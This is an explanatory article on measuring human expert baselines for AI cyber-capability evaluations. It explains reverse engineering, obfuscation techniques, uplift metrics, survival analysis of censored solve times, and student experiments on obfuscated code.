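# Human expert baselines for AI cyber evaluations: evidence from studies of reverse engineers

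## Human baselines, uplift and the work of reverse engineering

Evaluations of AI systems' computer security skills often compare the systems with people. A developer may report that a model solved a puzzle that would have taken an expert ten hours, or that beginners solved more puzzles with the model's help than without it. Both claims depend on a human baseline, which is a measured level of human performance on the tasks the AI system attempts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with people across a wide range of abilities, recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI, and using a sample that represents adults with at least an upper secondary education. Matching the conditions also makes sense for security evaluations, but they need a narrower sample, because most adults have never looked inside a compiled program and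 would score near zero whether the task was easy or hard for a specialist. Evaluators therefore have to decide who qualifies and how much time to give them.

Reverse engineering is a good place to study those decisions. It means working out what a program does, and how, without its original source code or documentation. In *SoK*, a survey of language models in reverse engineering, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trace the term to the mid-twentieth century, when it described the systematic study of captured equipment. They credit its standard definition in software to a 1990 paper by Chikofsky and Cross. Analysts use reverse engineering to learn what malware does, security researchers use it to find vulnerabilities in programs whose source they cannot get, and others use it to remove licence checks. An experimenter can make the task harder without changing what the program does, which is much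 more difficult in most other kinds of skilled work.

### From source code to binary, and part of the way back

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C. A compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes, and the resulting file is a binary. *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) describes source code as having two channels. The algorithmic channel determines what the program does. The natural-language channel consists of names, comments and layout, which show a human reader what the code is for. A processor does not need names and comments, and compilation discards most of them. Many vendors also strip the binary, which removes the table of function names that the compiler left in it.

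A disassembler turns the binary into assembly language, a readable listing of the processor's instructions. The listing is faithful but long, since a loop that takes one line in C can take many instructions. A decompiler goes further and produces approximate source code. Ghidra, a free toolkit from the US National Security Agency, contains both. Al-Kaswan and colleagues show what it does to a short function from an open-source networking library. The original is in C; with its one-line test spelled out and a parameter renamed, it reads:

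```c
// The number that identifies a stream's source, or 0 if no socket exists
uint32_t rtp_sess_ssrc(const struct rtp_sock *socket) {
    if (socket == NULL)
        return 0;
    return socket->enc.ssrc;
}
```

After compilation, stripping and decompilation the same function looks like this. The comments are explanations for the reader; Ghidra supplies none.

```c
ulong FUN_00100d30(long param_1) {       // placeholder name, from an address
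    uint local_14;                       // a variable of unknown purpose
    if (param_1 == 0) {                  // did the caller pass anything?
        local_14 = 0;                    // if not, the answer is zero
    } else {
        local_14 = *(uint *)(param_1 + 4); // else read the number 4 bytes in
    }
    return (ulong)local_14;              // hand the answer back
}
```

The output preserves the logic but contains no reference to a socket or a stream. To learn what sits four bytes into that record, an analyst has to find other functions that use it, and a single binary can hold hundreds of functions like this. Some of the lost information cannot be recovered. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a record for a point with members `x` and `y`, which a decompiler renders as an array of two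 numbers. An analyst may guess that the array holds a point and still not know whether the coordinates are Cartesian or polar. Decompiled code can also be wrong, because three bytes of data followed by one unused byte look the same as four bytes of data.

Static analysis means reading code in any of these forms without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the program, typically in a debugger, which halts it at a chosen instruction and shows the contents of memory. With the function above, a static analyst would search for the code that writes the number, while a dynamic analyst could halt the program as the function returns and read the number. Lecture slides from the University of Arizona make the same distinction between protections. Changes to the code that stay fixed while the program runs hinder static analysis but can be attacked by debugging and tracing. A program that keeps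 rewriting itself as it runs is meant to hinder dynamic analysis too. An experiment that gives people a code listing and forbids them to run it therefore measures a different skill from one that gives them a debugger, even if the program is the same.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation changes a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Collberg, Thomborson and Low made the case for automating it in *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997), when programs in the new language Java were easy to decompile. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, a survey of 571 papers, start from the position that attackers who control the machine will always succeed given enough time and resources. The defender aims to make the attack cost more than it earns. Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical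 Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students*, count ordinary compilation as a protection because many vendors ship binaries to keep their source code private. If protection amounts to delay, hours of skilled human work are a natural unit for measuring it, which gives the field reason to time people working on obfuscated programs.

De Sutter and colleagues define thirty classes of protection. A handful of them turn up again and again in experiments with people.

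Identifier renaming replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones, so `isExpired(licence)` becomes `a(b)`. It matters most for languages such as Java, whose compiled form keeps the programmer's names, whereas a stripped C binary has already lost them.

An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance and the analyst has to work out. The test `if (y * (y + 1) % 2 == 0)` always succeeds, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. The obfuscator can then put any code in the other branch, and an analyst who doesn't notice this will spend time on code that never runs.

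Control-flow flattening hides the order in which a program's code runs. The obfuscator cuts a function into numbered blocks and puts them inside a loop, where a dispatcher picks the next block according to a state variable. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng and Saha, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns `x + 1` for positive `x` and `x - 1` otherwise. Flattening turns it into a loop around three blocks, the first of which contains only `state = (x > 0) ? 1 : 2`. Three blocks are easy to follow, but with two hundred, the analyst has to recover the order of execution by tracking the values that `state` takes.

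Data encoding leaves the order alone and disguises the values. Tigress, an obfuscator for C programs, can replace an integer *v* by *v′* = *a·v* + *b*, where *a* is a random odd number and *b* a random number. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 7, the value 5 sits in memory as 22, and adding 1 to *v* turns into adding 3 to *v′*. Multiplication comes out worse. The encoded product of *v* and *w* is

*a*⁻¹(*v′w′* − *bv′* − *bw′* + *b*²) + *b*,

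where *a*⁻¹ is the number that undoes multiplication by *a* in the processor's wrap-around arithmetic (it exists because *a* is odd). A single multiplication has become a sum of several terms, and in the example in Tigress's documentation the constants run to ten digits. Obfuscators can also merge variables. Teaching slides from Verimag, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble, pack an integer and a character into one larger number; a simple way to do so is `ab = 256*a + b`, for `b` between 0 and 255. No place in memory then holds `a` by itself.

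Virtualization translates part of the program into instructions for a processor that does not exist, and adds an interpreter that runs them. The statement `x = x + 1` might become the two bytes `07 01`, with an interpreter that treats 07 as "add the next byte to x". An analyst who decompiles the binary gets the interpreter's code, but the protected logic is still a block of meaningless-looking data. To read it, the analyst first has to work out the invented instruction set. That set varies from one protected program to another, as *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020) describes, so working out one may not help much with the next.

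Two experiments on the same named obfuscation, such as opaque predicates, can require very different amounts of work. De Sutter and colleagues warn that an optimising compiler can delete code that appears redundant, so an obfuscation applied to the source may be missing from the binary. At the other extreme, they list a combination of nine protections that industry specialists had chosen for realistic commercial use.

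### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Claims about AI and human skill in security usually concern one of three comparisons, each of which calls for different groups of people.

To test whether AI alone matches an expert, evaluators compare the AI system's results with those of experts who work without it. Statements about the hours an expert would need belong to this kind of comparison, as do time horizons, which measure the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take experts. To test whether AI helps a novice, evaluators compare novices who work with AI to similar novices who work without it. The difference in their results is the uplift, and measuring it requires no experts. To test whether AI turns a novice into an expert, evaluators compare novices with AI to experts without it.

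Whether an AI system matches experts when it works alone, how much it helps novices, and whether novices using it reach expert level are separate questions. A system might match experts alone but do little for novices, who may not know what to ask for or may overrule a correct answer. It might also fail alone but help a great deal, such as by explaining decompiled functions to a person who can operate the debugger. Novices can also improve greatly and remain far below any professional. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) separates these comparisons by reporting results for novices with AI, novices without AI, AI alone and experts.

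Policy documents are often less careful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's threshold for dangerous cyber capability, which refers to "material uplift" for a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations. Testing for this would mean comparing how people who are neither beginners nor experts perform with and without AI. The assessment faults the developer for never saying how much uplift is material. The developer's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to "expert-level" instruction that gives material uplift to a non-expert. It is unclear whether the non-expert must only improve or must match an expert's results.

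*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments that assign people to work with or without AI, points out that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline includes AI assistance. This matters more each year. Hu and colleagues found 18 open-source projects that apply language models to reverse engineering, so experts tested without AI may be working without tools they use every day. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that control groups of novices without AI usually keep basic internet access, and that search engines now show them AI output.

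### Putting a number on uplift

Let *p*₁ be the probability that a novice with AI solves a task within the time limit, and *p*₀ the same probability for a novice without AI. Uplift as a difference in success probability is

*U* = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

Solve time is the working time from the start of a task to a correct solution. With *T*₁ and *T*₀ for the median solve times of the two groups, uplift as a ratio of solve times is

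*R* = *T*₀ / *T*₁.

A positive *U*, or an *R* above 1, means that AI helped, but a study may find that it didn't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" suggests an improvement before anyone has measured one.

In a hypothetical test, experts, novices and an AI system each have eight hours to recover the password check from the same obfuscated binary.

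| Group | Solved within 8 hours | Median solve time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 90% | 1 hour |
| Novices alone | 60% | 6 hours |
| Novices with AI | 90% | 3 hours |
| AI alone | 50% | not compared |

The medians cover everyone in a group, with those who ran out of time (censored times) ranked as slower than eight hours. AI alone falls 40 percentage points short of the experts. It does help novices, with *U* = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and *R* = 6/3 = 2. Novices with AI succeed as often as experts but take three times as long, so whether AI turns novices into experts depends on whether one measures success or speed. The equal success rates also depend on the eight-hour limit. If the session had ended after two hours, the rates would have differed, because at least half of the experts would have finished but fewer than half of the novices with AI.

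Other measures give quite different-sounding scores for the same novices. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the probability without it, which for the puzzle is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. The novices' odds are nine to one with AI and three to two without, so their odds ratio is 6. "30 points", "1.5 times", "twice as fast" and "six times the odds" can therefore all describe one experiment. Ratios also don't show the starting point, since a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate but adds only one solver in a hundred. The two success rates are more useful to a reader than any single multiple, because the other figures for the puzzle, except the ratio of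 times, can be calculated from them.

### Why research on program comprehension matters here

Researchers were timing people on work of this kind long before anyone wanted a baseline for AI. Program comprehension is the branch of software engineering that studies how people understand code. In a typical experiment, participants answer questions about a program or change it, and researchers record whether they succeed and how long they take. People who study software protection adopted this format to measure how much harder obfuscation makes an attacker's work. Zhang and colleagues found 31 distinct publications on human reverse engineering from 2006 to 2025. Participants worked on a task in 25 of them, and the other six relied on surveys or interviews.

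Decompilers link the fields because they turn a binary into something like C, which a reverse engineer reads with many of the skills that any developer brings to unfamiliar code. Zhang and colleagues think the overlap is large enough for findings about developers to be useful, but they note that the skills and thought processes are not identical, particularly when the binary is obfuscated. In some of these experiments, people work unaided on the same program in clear and in obfuscated form, which is close to what an AI evaluation needs as a human baseline. The time allowed varied widely, from an hour to thirty days in the experiments that De Sutter and colleagues list, so a participant who failed in a one-hour study might have succeeded with thirty days.

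## How to read solve times when many people never finish

If an experimenter gives twenty people eight hours to solve a binary and only some of them finish, the solve times for the rest are censored, which means we know only that they would have needed longer than they spent. An estimate such as "experts need three hours" therefore depends on how the experimenter counted the people who never finished, and in reverse engineering there can be many of them.

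### Why solve times have a long tail

Solve times can't be negative but have no upper limit, and they tend to bunch near the low end, with a few very long ones. Researchers often model such times with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016), a study of the time people leave between one activity and the next, suggests a reason. If the logarithm of a time is the sum of many factors, none of them dominant, the central limit theorem pushes it towards a bell curve. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying times, so this should happen when each factor multiplies the solve time. For example, not recognising a cipher might double an analyst's time, and a lucky guess might halve it.

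Educational testing has long used the model. In van der Linden's *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, each person has a speed, each item has a time intensity, and the expected logarithm of the response time is the intensity minus the speed. A faster person is therefore faster by the same factor on every item. In work closer to security, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that professionals' times on software tasks were also roughly lognormal.

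Two numbers fix a lognormal distribution: the median *m* and the standard deviation of the logarithms, σ. The probability that a randomly chosen person has solved the task by time *t* is

*F*(*t*) = Φ((ln *t* − ln *m*)/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Take a task with a median of 4 hours and σ = 1. Half of all people solve it within 4 hours, and about two-thirds need between 1.5 and 11 hours. The arithmetic mean is 6.6 hours, because the slowest people pull it up.

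The geometric mean is less sensitive to very long times than the arithmetic mean. One calculates it by averaging the logarithms of the times and exponentiating the result. Times of 1, 4 and 16 hours have an arithmetic mean of 7 hours and a geometric mean of 4. In a lognormal distribution the geometric mean equals the median, which makes it an attractive summary when there are only a few times. But it requires a solve time for every person, and people who gave up don't have one.

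### How much programmers differ

The best-known figure for differences between programmers is 28 to 1. It comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), which tested whether programmers debug faster at an interactive terminal than when they hand in their program and wait two hours for the result. Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs, one that evaluated algebraic equations and one that found the path through a maze. Debugging ended when the program handled a standard set of inputs without error. The slowest programmer spent 170 hours debugging the algebra program and the fastest spent 6. For the maze program, the slowest spent 26 hours and the fastest spent 1.

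Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reanalyzed the raw data. The 28:1 ratio of slowest to fastest mixed people who had worked interactively with people who had to wait for their results. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve people had also written in assembly language instead of the recommended high-level language, and without them the largest ratio fell to 9.5 to 1. Even a corrected ratio is a poor measure, because it tends to grow with the number of people, as a larger group is more likely to include someone unusually slow.

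Prechelt proposed dividing the median time of a group's slower half by the median time of its faster half, which amounts to dividing the 75th percentile by the 25th. Across 61 tasks from software engineering experiments, with 614 participants in all, the slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half. Most participants were students, but he cites a field study of 166 professional developers with a ratio of 1.9. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports that in a later data set of his, the slowest Java programmer took 17 times as long as the fastest, while the 75th percentile was only 2.55 times the 25th.

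Prechelt's data also had a long tail for every kind of task except reviewing code for defects. He thought that the times for some tasks might have two or more peaks, because people choose methods that suit the task to different degrees. That seems likely in reverse engineering, where one person might halt the program in a debugger and read the password from memory while another spends a day on the decompiled code. Another weakness of the lognormal model is that it implies everybody finishes eventually, when some novices never would.

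For a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the 75th percentile to the 25th is *e* to the power 1.35σ. Prechelt's typical ratio of 2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.5, while a σ of 1 gives a ratio of nearly 4. The examples below mostly use σ = 1, which is wider than is typical of his 61 tasks but consistent with the 1968 experiment, where his corrected ratios range from 2.4 to 7.2. He warns that his collection may understate the spread in practice, where people's backgrounds vary more than those of computer science students.

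Differences between people also make it hard for small experiments to detect real effects. In half of the experiments in Prechelt's collection, the tool or method being tested changed the average time by 14% or less, after he allowed for chance, while people within a group routinely differed by a factor of two. Even with at least twelve people in each group, a statistical test had on average less than a 40% chance of detecting a real difference in time. A small study that reports "no significant difference" in speed between two groups may have had too few people to detect one.

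### What reverse engineering studies report

Few studies of reverse engineering appear to publish the distribution of solve times, and most give averages. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) cites an experiment in which people needed 39 minutes on average to answer malware-analysis questions about decompiled snippets of under 150 lines. An average alone doesn't show the spread, or how many people got the answers wrong.

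*An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) does give individual times for a neighbouring field, the reverse engineering of computer chips. Eight people had to find and remove a watermark from a netlist, which lists a circuit's components and their connections. All eight succeeded, taking 254 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 74 minutes. The standard deviation was 29% of the mean, compared with typically roughly 50% in Prechelt's groups. But with only eight people and no failures, the study is weak evidence about solve times for an obfuscated binary that half of those who try fail to solve.

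*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows the distribution of times more clearly, though its tasks were tiny. Fifty computer science undergraduates worked out by hand what short functions would return, and most of the functions were obfuscated. Of 600 answers, 36.5% were correct. The median response time was 142.7 seconds for correct answers and 127 seconds for incorrect ones. Both groups had a long right tail, and some people spent up to 20 minutes on a single question. The most extreme times mostly ended in wrong answers, so timing only the correct answers would have excluded most of the people who struggled longest.

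A reported solve time may not be the time someone took to reach a correct answer. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026) reports solve times for 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices on two binaries, but the clock stopped when participants felt satisfied with their understanding, whether or not it was correct. Experts averaged 65 minutes on the first binary and 69 on the second, and novices averaged 71 and 70. Although the times were similar, experts understood the programs better, averaging 5.4 and 4.2 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 8, while novices averaged 3.8 and 2.5. To account for this, the study divides each score by the minutes spent, which is better than using time alone but favours people who stop early. Someone who picks up two easy points in ten minutes gets a higher rate than someone who understands the whole program in an hour.

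### Counting the people who stop

If everyone works until they succeed or the session ends, we can find the median solve time by ranking those who ran out of time as slower than the limit. If fewer than half succeed within, say, an eight-hour limit, we know only that the median is more than eight hours.

People who leave early make solve times harder to interpret. *REVERSIM* (2023), a platform for experiments on hardware reverse engineering, lets participants skip a task after four failed attempts or a set time so that nobody gets stuck, and it ends the session after 75 minutes. Someone who skipped after ten minutes might have solved the task in twelve minutes or in two hours. Ranking that person last ignores this difference, and dropping them from the data is worse.

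The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of people who are still without a solution at each moment. People count for as long as they are working and drop out of the calculation when they leave. Each time somebody solves the task, one multiplies the current share by the fraction of those still working who did not solve it at that moment:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*) over all solve times up to *t*,

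where *dᵢ* is the number of people who solve the task at the *i*-th solve time and *nᵢ* is the number still working just before it. *Too much information* (2022) applies the same estimator to software that solves logic formulas, because researchers who test such programs also have to cut off the longest runs.

Suppose eight people each get eight hours with an obfuscated binary. Four solve it, after 1, 2, 4 and 6 hours. One gives up after 3 hours and another after 5, and two are still working when the session ends.

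| Hour | What happens | Working just before | Share still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one solves it | 8 | 1 × 7/8 = 0.875 |
| 2 | one solves it | 7 | 0.875 × 6/7 = 0.75 |
| 3 | one gives up | 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | one solves it | 5 | 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.6 |
| 5 | one gives up | 4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | one solves it | 3 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |
| 8 | session ends | 2 | 0.4 |

The curve first drops to one half or below at 6 hours, so the estimated median is 6 hours. The four people who succeeded had a median solve time of 3 hours and a geometric mean of 2.6 hours. Leaving out the other four participants would make the task look at most half as long.

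Restricted mean time is the average time people spend without a solution, up to a fixed limit. It equals the area under the curve up to that limit, which here is 1 + 0.875 + (2 × 0.75) + (2 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.4), or about 5.4 hours out of 8. Unlike the median, you can calculate it even when most people fail. But it depends on the limit, so a restricted mean over eight hours isn't comparable to one over two hours.

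The Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that the two people who gave up were as likely to succeed as those who carried on, which is why it estimates that 60% would solve the task within eight hours when only half of the group did. But people tend to give up because they are stuck. If neither would have succeeded by the end of the session, the success rate is 50% and the restricted mean rises to 5.6 hours. The difference is small here, but the assumption could determine the result if half the participants had left early. A session limit that applies to everyone does not cause this problem, because it stops people regardless of how they are doing.

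### What happens when only successes count

When a study has a time limit, averaging only the successful attempts underestimates how long a task takes. The limit excludes the slowest people, and it excludes more of them when the task is harder.

The size of the error can be worked out for lognormal times. Let the limit be 8 hours and let *a* = (ln 8 − ln *m*)/σ, which places the limit on the bell curve of log times. A share Φ(*a*) of people finish. The average logarithm of their times is ln *m* − σφ(*a*)/Φ(*a*), where φ(*a*) is the height of the bell curve at *a*, so the geometric mean of the successes is

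*G* = *m* × exp(−σφ(*a*)/Φ(*a*)).

For a task with a true median of 4 hours and σ = 1, *a* is 0.69 and 76% of people finish. The fraction φ(*a*)/Φ(*a*) is 0.314/0.756 = 0.415, so *G* is 4 × *e*^(−0.415), or 2.6 hours. The same calculation gives the following values for other tasks with the same spread and limit.

| True median | Finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 57 minutes |
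| 4 hours | 76% | 2.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 24% | 4.4 hours |
| 64 hours | 2% | 5.6 hours |

The 16-hour task is four times as long as the 4-hour task, but its average successful time is only 1.7 times as long. A task that would take the median expert 64 hours would appear to take an afternoon, because the average of successful times can't exceed the time limit. The error is smaller, but still present, when participants differ less from one another. With σ = 0.5, the average successful time is 3.7 hours for the 4-hour task and 6.4 hours for the 16-hour task. Recruiting more participants doesn't reduce the error, because they face the same limit.

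The error makes AI systems look weaker than they are when compared with people. If an AI system solves the 16-hour task, the evaluator credits it with a 4.4-hour task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this shortens the ratings, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

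One remedy is to fit the lognormal curve to everyone, including those who didn't finish. Each person who finished contributes the probability density at their solve time, and each person who didn't contributes 1 − *F*(*c*), the probability of needing longer than the time *c* at which they stopped. The analyst then picks the *m* and σ that make all the records most probable. This can recover a median beyond the time limit, but only by assuming that the lognormal curve still holds there, where no solve times were recorded. With 24% finishing, the 16-hour figure would be extrapolated from the fastest quarter of the group.

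Chance also adds error to solve-time estimates when few people attempt each task. METR typically has about four human attempts per task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Even if all four people succeed with no time limit, the mean of their log times has a standard error of 1/√4 = 0.5 when the log times have a standard deviation (σ) of 1. For a task with a median of 4 hours, the 95% range is then about 1.5 to 11 hours.

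### The fastest of many solvers

Competitions record the first solve time, the time the fastest team needed. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses it to grade the difficulty of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. It can be very different from the time a typical solver would take.

Suppose *n* solvers start together and work independently. The probability that one of them has not finished by time *t* is 1 − *F*(*t*), and the probability that none has finished is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that at least one has finished is therefore

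*Fₙ*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *F*(*t*))ⁿ.

The typical first solve comes when *Fₙ*(*t*) reaches one half, which means *F*(*t*) = 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*). With 500 solvers, *F*(*t*) is 0.0014, so any given solver has about a one in 700 chance of finishing by then. This point is 2.99 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve. For the task with a median of 4 hours and σ = 1, the time is 4 × *e*^(−2.99) hours, or 12 minutes.

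Computer solvers show the same effect clearly, because separate runs of a program really are independent. *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem* (2026) studies a puzzle about placing points on a grid so that no three lie on a line. Its experiments ran 384 copies of a solver in parallel, each with a different random seed, and used a pilot to find a cutoff by which at least one copy would succeed about 99% of the time. By the formula, each copy needs only a 1.2% chance of succeeding before the cutoff. The time to the first solution therefore depends almost entirely on how often a run succeeds unusually early, rather than on how long a typical run takes.

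A first solve time depends on the difficulty of the task, the number of solvers and how much they differ in speed. All the entries below are for a task with a median solve time of 4 hours.

| Independent solvers | Typical first solve, σ = 0.5 | Typical first solve, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 10 | 1 hour 53 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 500 | 54 minutes | 12 minutes |

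The first solve comes at 54 minutes both for ten people whose solve times vary widely and for 500 whose times are fairly similar. Estimating an expert's typical time from a first solve therefore requires knowing both the number of serious attempts and the spread of solve times. The estimate is also sensitive to the fastest times in the distribution, where a lognormal curve is least likely to be accurate, because even the most skilled person needs some minimum time to read a binary, work out its password check and type in the answer.

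### When AI changes who finishes

The same filtering can distort a trial of AI assistance. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but AI may change which people finish, and then the finishers in the two groups are no longer comparable.

Suppose ten novices working alone would need 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 12, 14, 15, 20 and 24 hours to solve a task, and the session lasts 8 hours. Suppose also that a helpful AI system halves every time, while a misleading one speeds nobody up and its wrong suggestions cause the people who would have needed 5 and 7 hours to give up.

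| Condition | Finish | Median time of finishers | Restricted mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 of 10 | 4 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Helpful AI | 8 of 10 | 4.25 hours | 5 hours |
| Misleading AI | 2 of 10 | 2.5 hours | 6.9 hours |

Judged by the finishers' median, the helpful system slows people down slightly, although it made every one of them twice as fast. It brought four slower people over the line, and their times of 5 to 7.5 hours now count in the average. The misleading system appears to make people 1.6 times as fast, when all it did was halve the number who succeed. (The restricted mean in its row counts the people who gave up as unsolved for the full 8 hours.)

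The success rates and the restricted means rank the three conditions correctly. But the restricted mean understates the helpful system's effect, giving a ratio of 6.5 to 5 instead of 2 to 1, because it leaves out the time the system saves beyond the eighth hour. Ranking all ten people gives a median of 5.5 hours with the helpful system and more than 8 without AI, so the ratio of medians is at least 1.45.

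A fair comparison of speed among finishers would use only the four novices who succeed with or without the helpful system. Their median falls from 4 hours to 2, which is the true effect. But in a real trial each person attempts the task in only one condition, so researchers cannot tell which of the eight finishers with AI would have finished without it.

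## Experiments on obfuscated source code and bytecode

The simplest way to measure how obfuscation affects people is to give them source code, or Java bytecode (the compiled form of a Java program) that researchers have already decompiled, instead of a binary. The researchers then ask them to find something in the code or change what it does. Participants don't need to know how to use a disassembler, and researchers can compare the same program with and without a given obfuscation. All the participants in the experiments below were students, and few had much practice in reverse engineering.

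### Names and false branches

In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) asked 74 students at four universities to attack two Java programs, a car-racing game of 1,215 lines and a chat program of 1,030. Each student had two sessions of two hours each. In each session, they answered two questions about one program and then made two changes to it. For the racing game, they had to find the width of the entrance to the refuelling area and the code that counts laps, then change the game so that the car could drive through the central island and the fuel didn't run down. Each question had one right answer, and the researchers used test cases to check the changes. Students could run the programs and use a debugger.

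Students received the programs as clear code, as code with random names in place of the original ones, or as code with opaque predicates, whose false branches more than tripled the length of the programs. Every student worked on both programs and received them in different versions. Each pair of figures in the table follows the order in which the versions are named, and the average times include only correct work.

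| Students | Versions compared | Questions right | Minutes per right answer | Changes right | Minutes per right change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's | clear / renamed | 11 of 18 / 8 of 20 | 7.4 / 19.0 | 15 of 18 / 8 of 20 | 11.4 / 14.8 |
| 22 PhD | clear / renamed | 23 of 38 / 27 of 44 | 4.8 / 12.5 | 33 of 38 / 24 of 40 | 4.5 / 9.9 |
| 16 master's | clear / opaque | 20 of 32 / 19 of 28 | 4.2 / 5.2 | 21 of 32 / 22 of 28 | 5.6 / 8.6 |
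| 13 master's | renamed / opaque | 8 of 22 / 13 of 25 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 6 of 8 / 9 of 12 | 11.5 / 11.3 |
| 13 bachelor's | renamed / opaque | 12 of 24 / 12 of 24 | 32.9 / 17.9 | 0 of 17 / 2 of 21 | too few |

Renaming slowed people down on the questions and stopped many of them from making the changes. In both experiments that compared renamed with clear code, right answers took about 2.6 times as long with renamed code. The PhD students got 61% of the questions right with either version, but their success rate at changing the program fell from 87% with clear code to 60% with renamed code. The master's students' rate fell from 83% to 40%. The odds of a correct change were about four times as high with clear code for the PhD students and about seven times as high for the master's students.

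Opaque predicates had less effect. Success was slightly higher with them than without, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and correct changes took about 50% longer. Ceccato and colleagues conclude that renaming, the simpler technique, protects better, but their head-to-head comparisons only partly support this. Among the second group of Trento master's students (fourth row), no difference between the two obfuscations was statistically significant. Among the bachelor's students, right answers took nearly twice as long with renaming as with opaque predicates, but hardly anyone managed to change the code in either version.

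The fourth row also leaves out some failures. Only 20 of the 50 change tasks in that experiment have a result, probably because most students ran out of time before they reached them. If the missing tasks count as failures, the success rates drop from 75% in both versions to 25% with renamed code and 35% with opaque predicates.

The students' questionnaires suggest why names mattered more. Students found the relevant code harder to locate after renaming, but opaque predicates didn't make this especially hard. Someone who wants unlimited fuel needs to find only the line that reduces the fuel, and can ignore most of the false branches around it. Running the program also shows which branches execute. However, the researchers inserted the opaque predicates into the source code because the available tools for adding them to bytecode made decompilers fail. The results therefore don't cover opaque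 predicates that a decompiler cannot handle, which would presumably delay a real attacker more.

Combining the two approaches seems to make code harder to understand. In *An(other) Exercise in Measuring the Strength of Source Code Obfuscation*, Zhuang, Protsenko and colleagues (2014) tested opaque predicates, name overloading (giving many different things the same name) and both together, and found that participants' performance fell as the level of obfuscation rose. According to Zhang and colleagues, the twelve participants had taken a reverse engineering course and had an hour with 1,215 lines of Java.

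### When stronger obfuscation seemed to help

Nguyen and colleagues had undergraduates work out by hand what functions would return. The original Python and JavaScript functions had fewer than fifteen lines, so the students didn't have to search for the relevant code. Each student had 75 minutes for twelve questions.

Each function appeared in one of five versions: clear, with meaningless names, with plausible but misleading names taken from other programs, with altered control flow, or with both altered control flow and meaningless names. Students spent an average of about 140 seconds on clear functions and roughly a minute longer on obfuscated ones. These averages include wrong answers. Accuracy depended on the language.

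| Version | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 43% (29 of 67) | 38% (24 of 64) |
| Meaningless names | 21% (10 of 47) | 53% (31 of 59) |
| Misleading names | 26% (16 of 61) | 50% (30 of 60) |
| Altered control flow | 26% (16 of 62) | 43% (26 of 61) |
| Altered control flow and meaningless names | 16% (10 of 63) | 48% (27 of 56) |

Students were least accurate on the most strongly obfuscated JavaScript, but in Python they did worst on unobfuscated code. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names led students to guess what a function did, and that removing the names made them trace it properly.

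The sample is too small to establish this. The gap between clear and renamed Python is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats all answers as independent when each student gave twelve, and because it picks out the largest of several gaps. The fall in JavaScript from 43% to 16% is 27 points with a standard error of about 8, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The experiment therefore shows that obfuscation can greatly reduce accuracy in JavaScript, but it found no clear harm to accuracy in Python.

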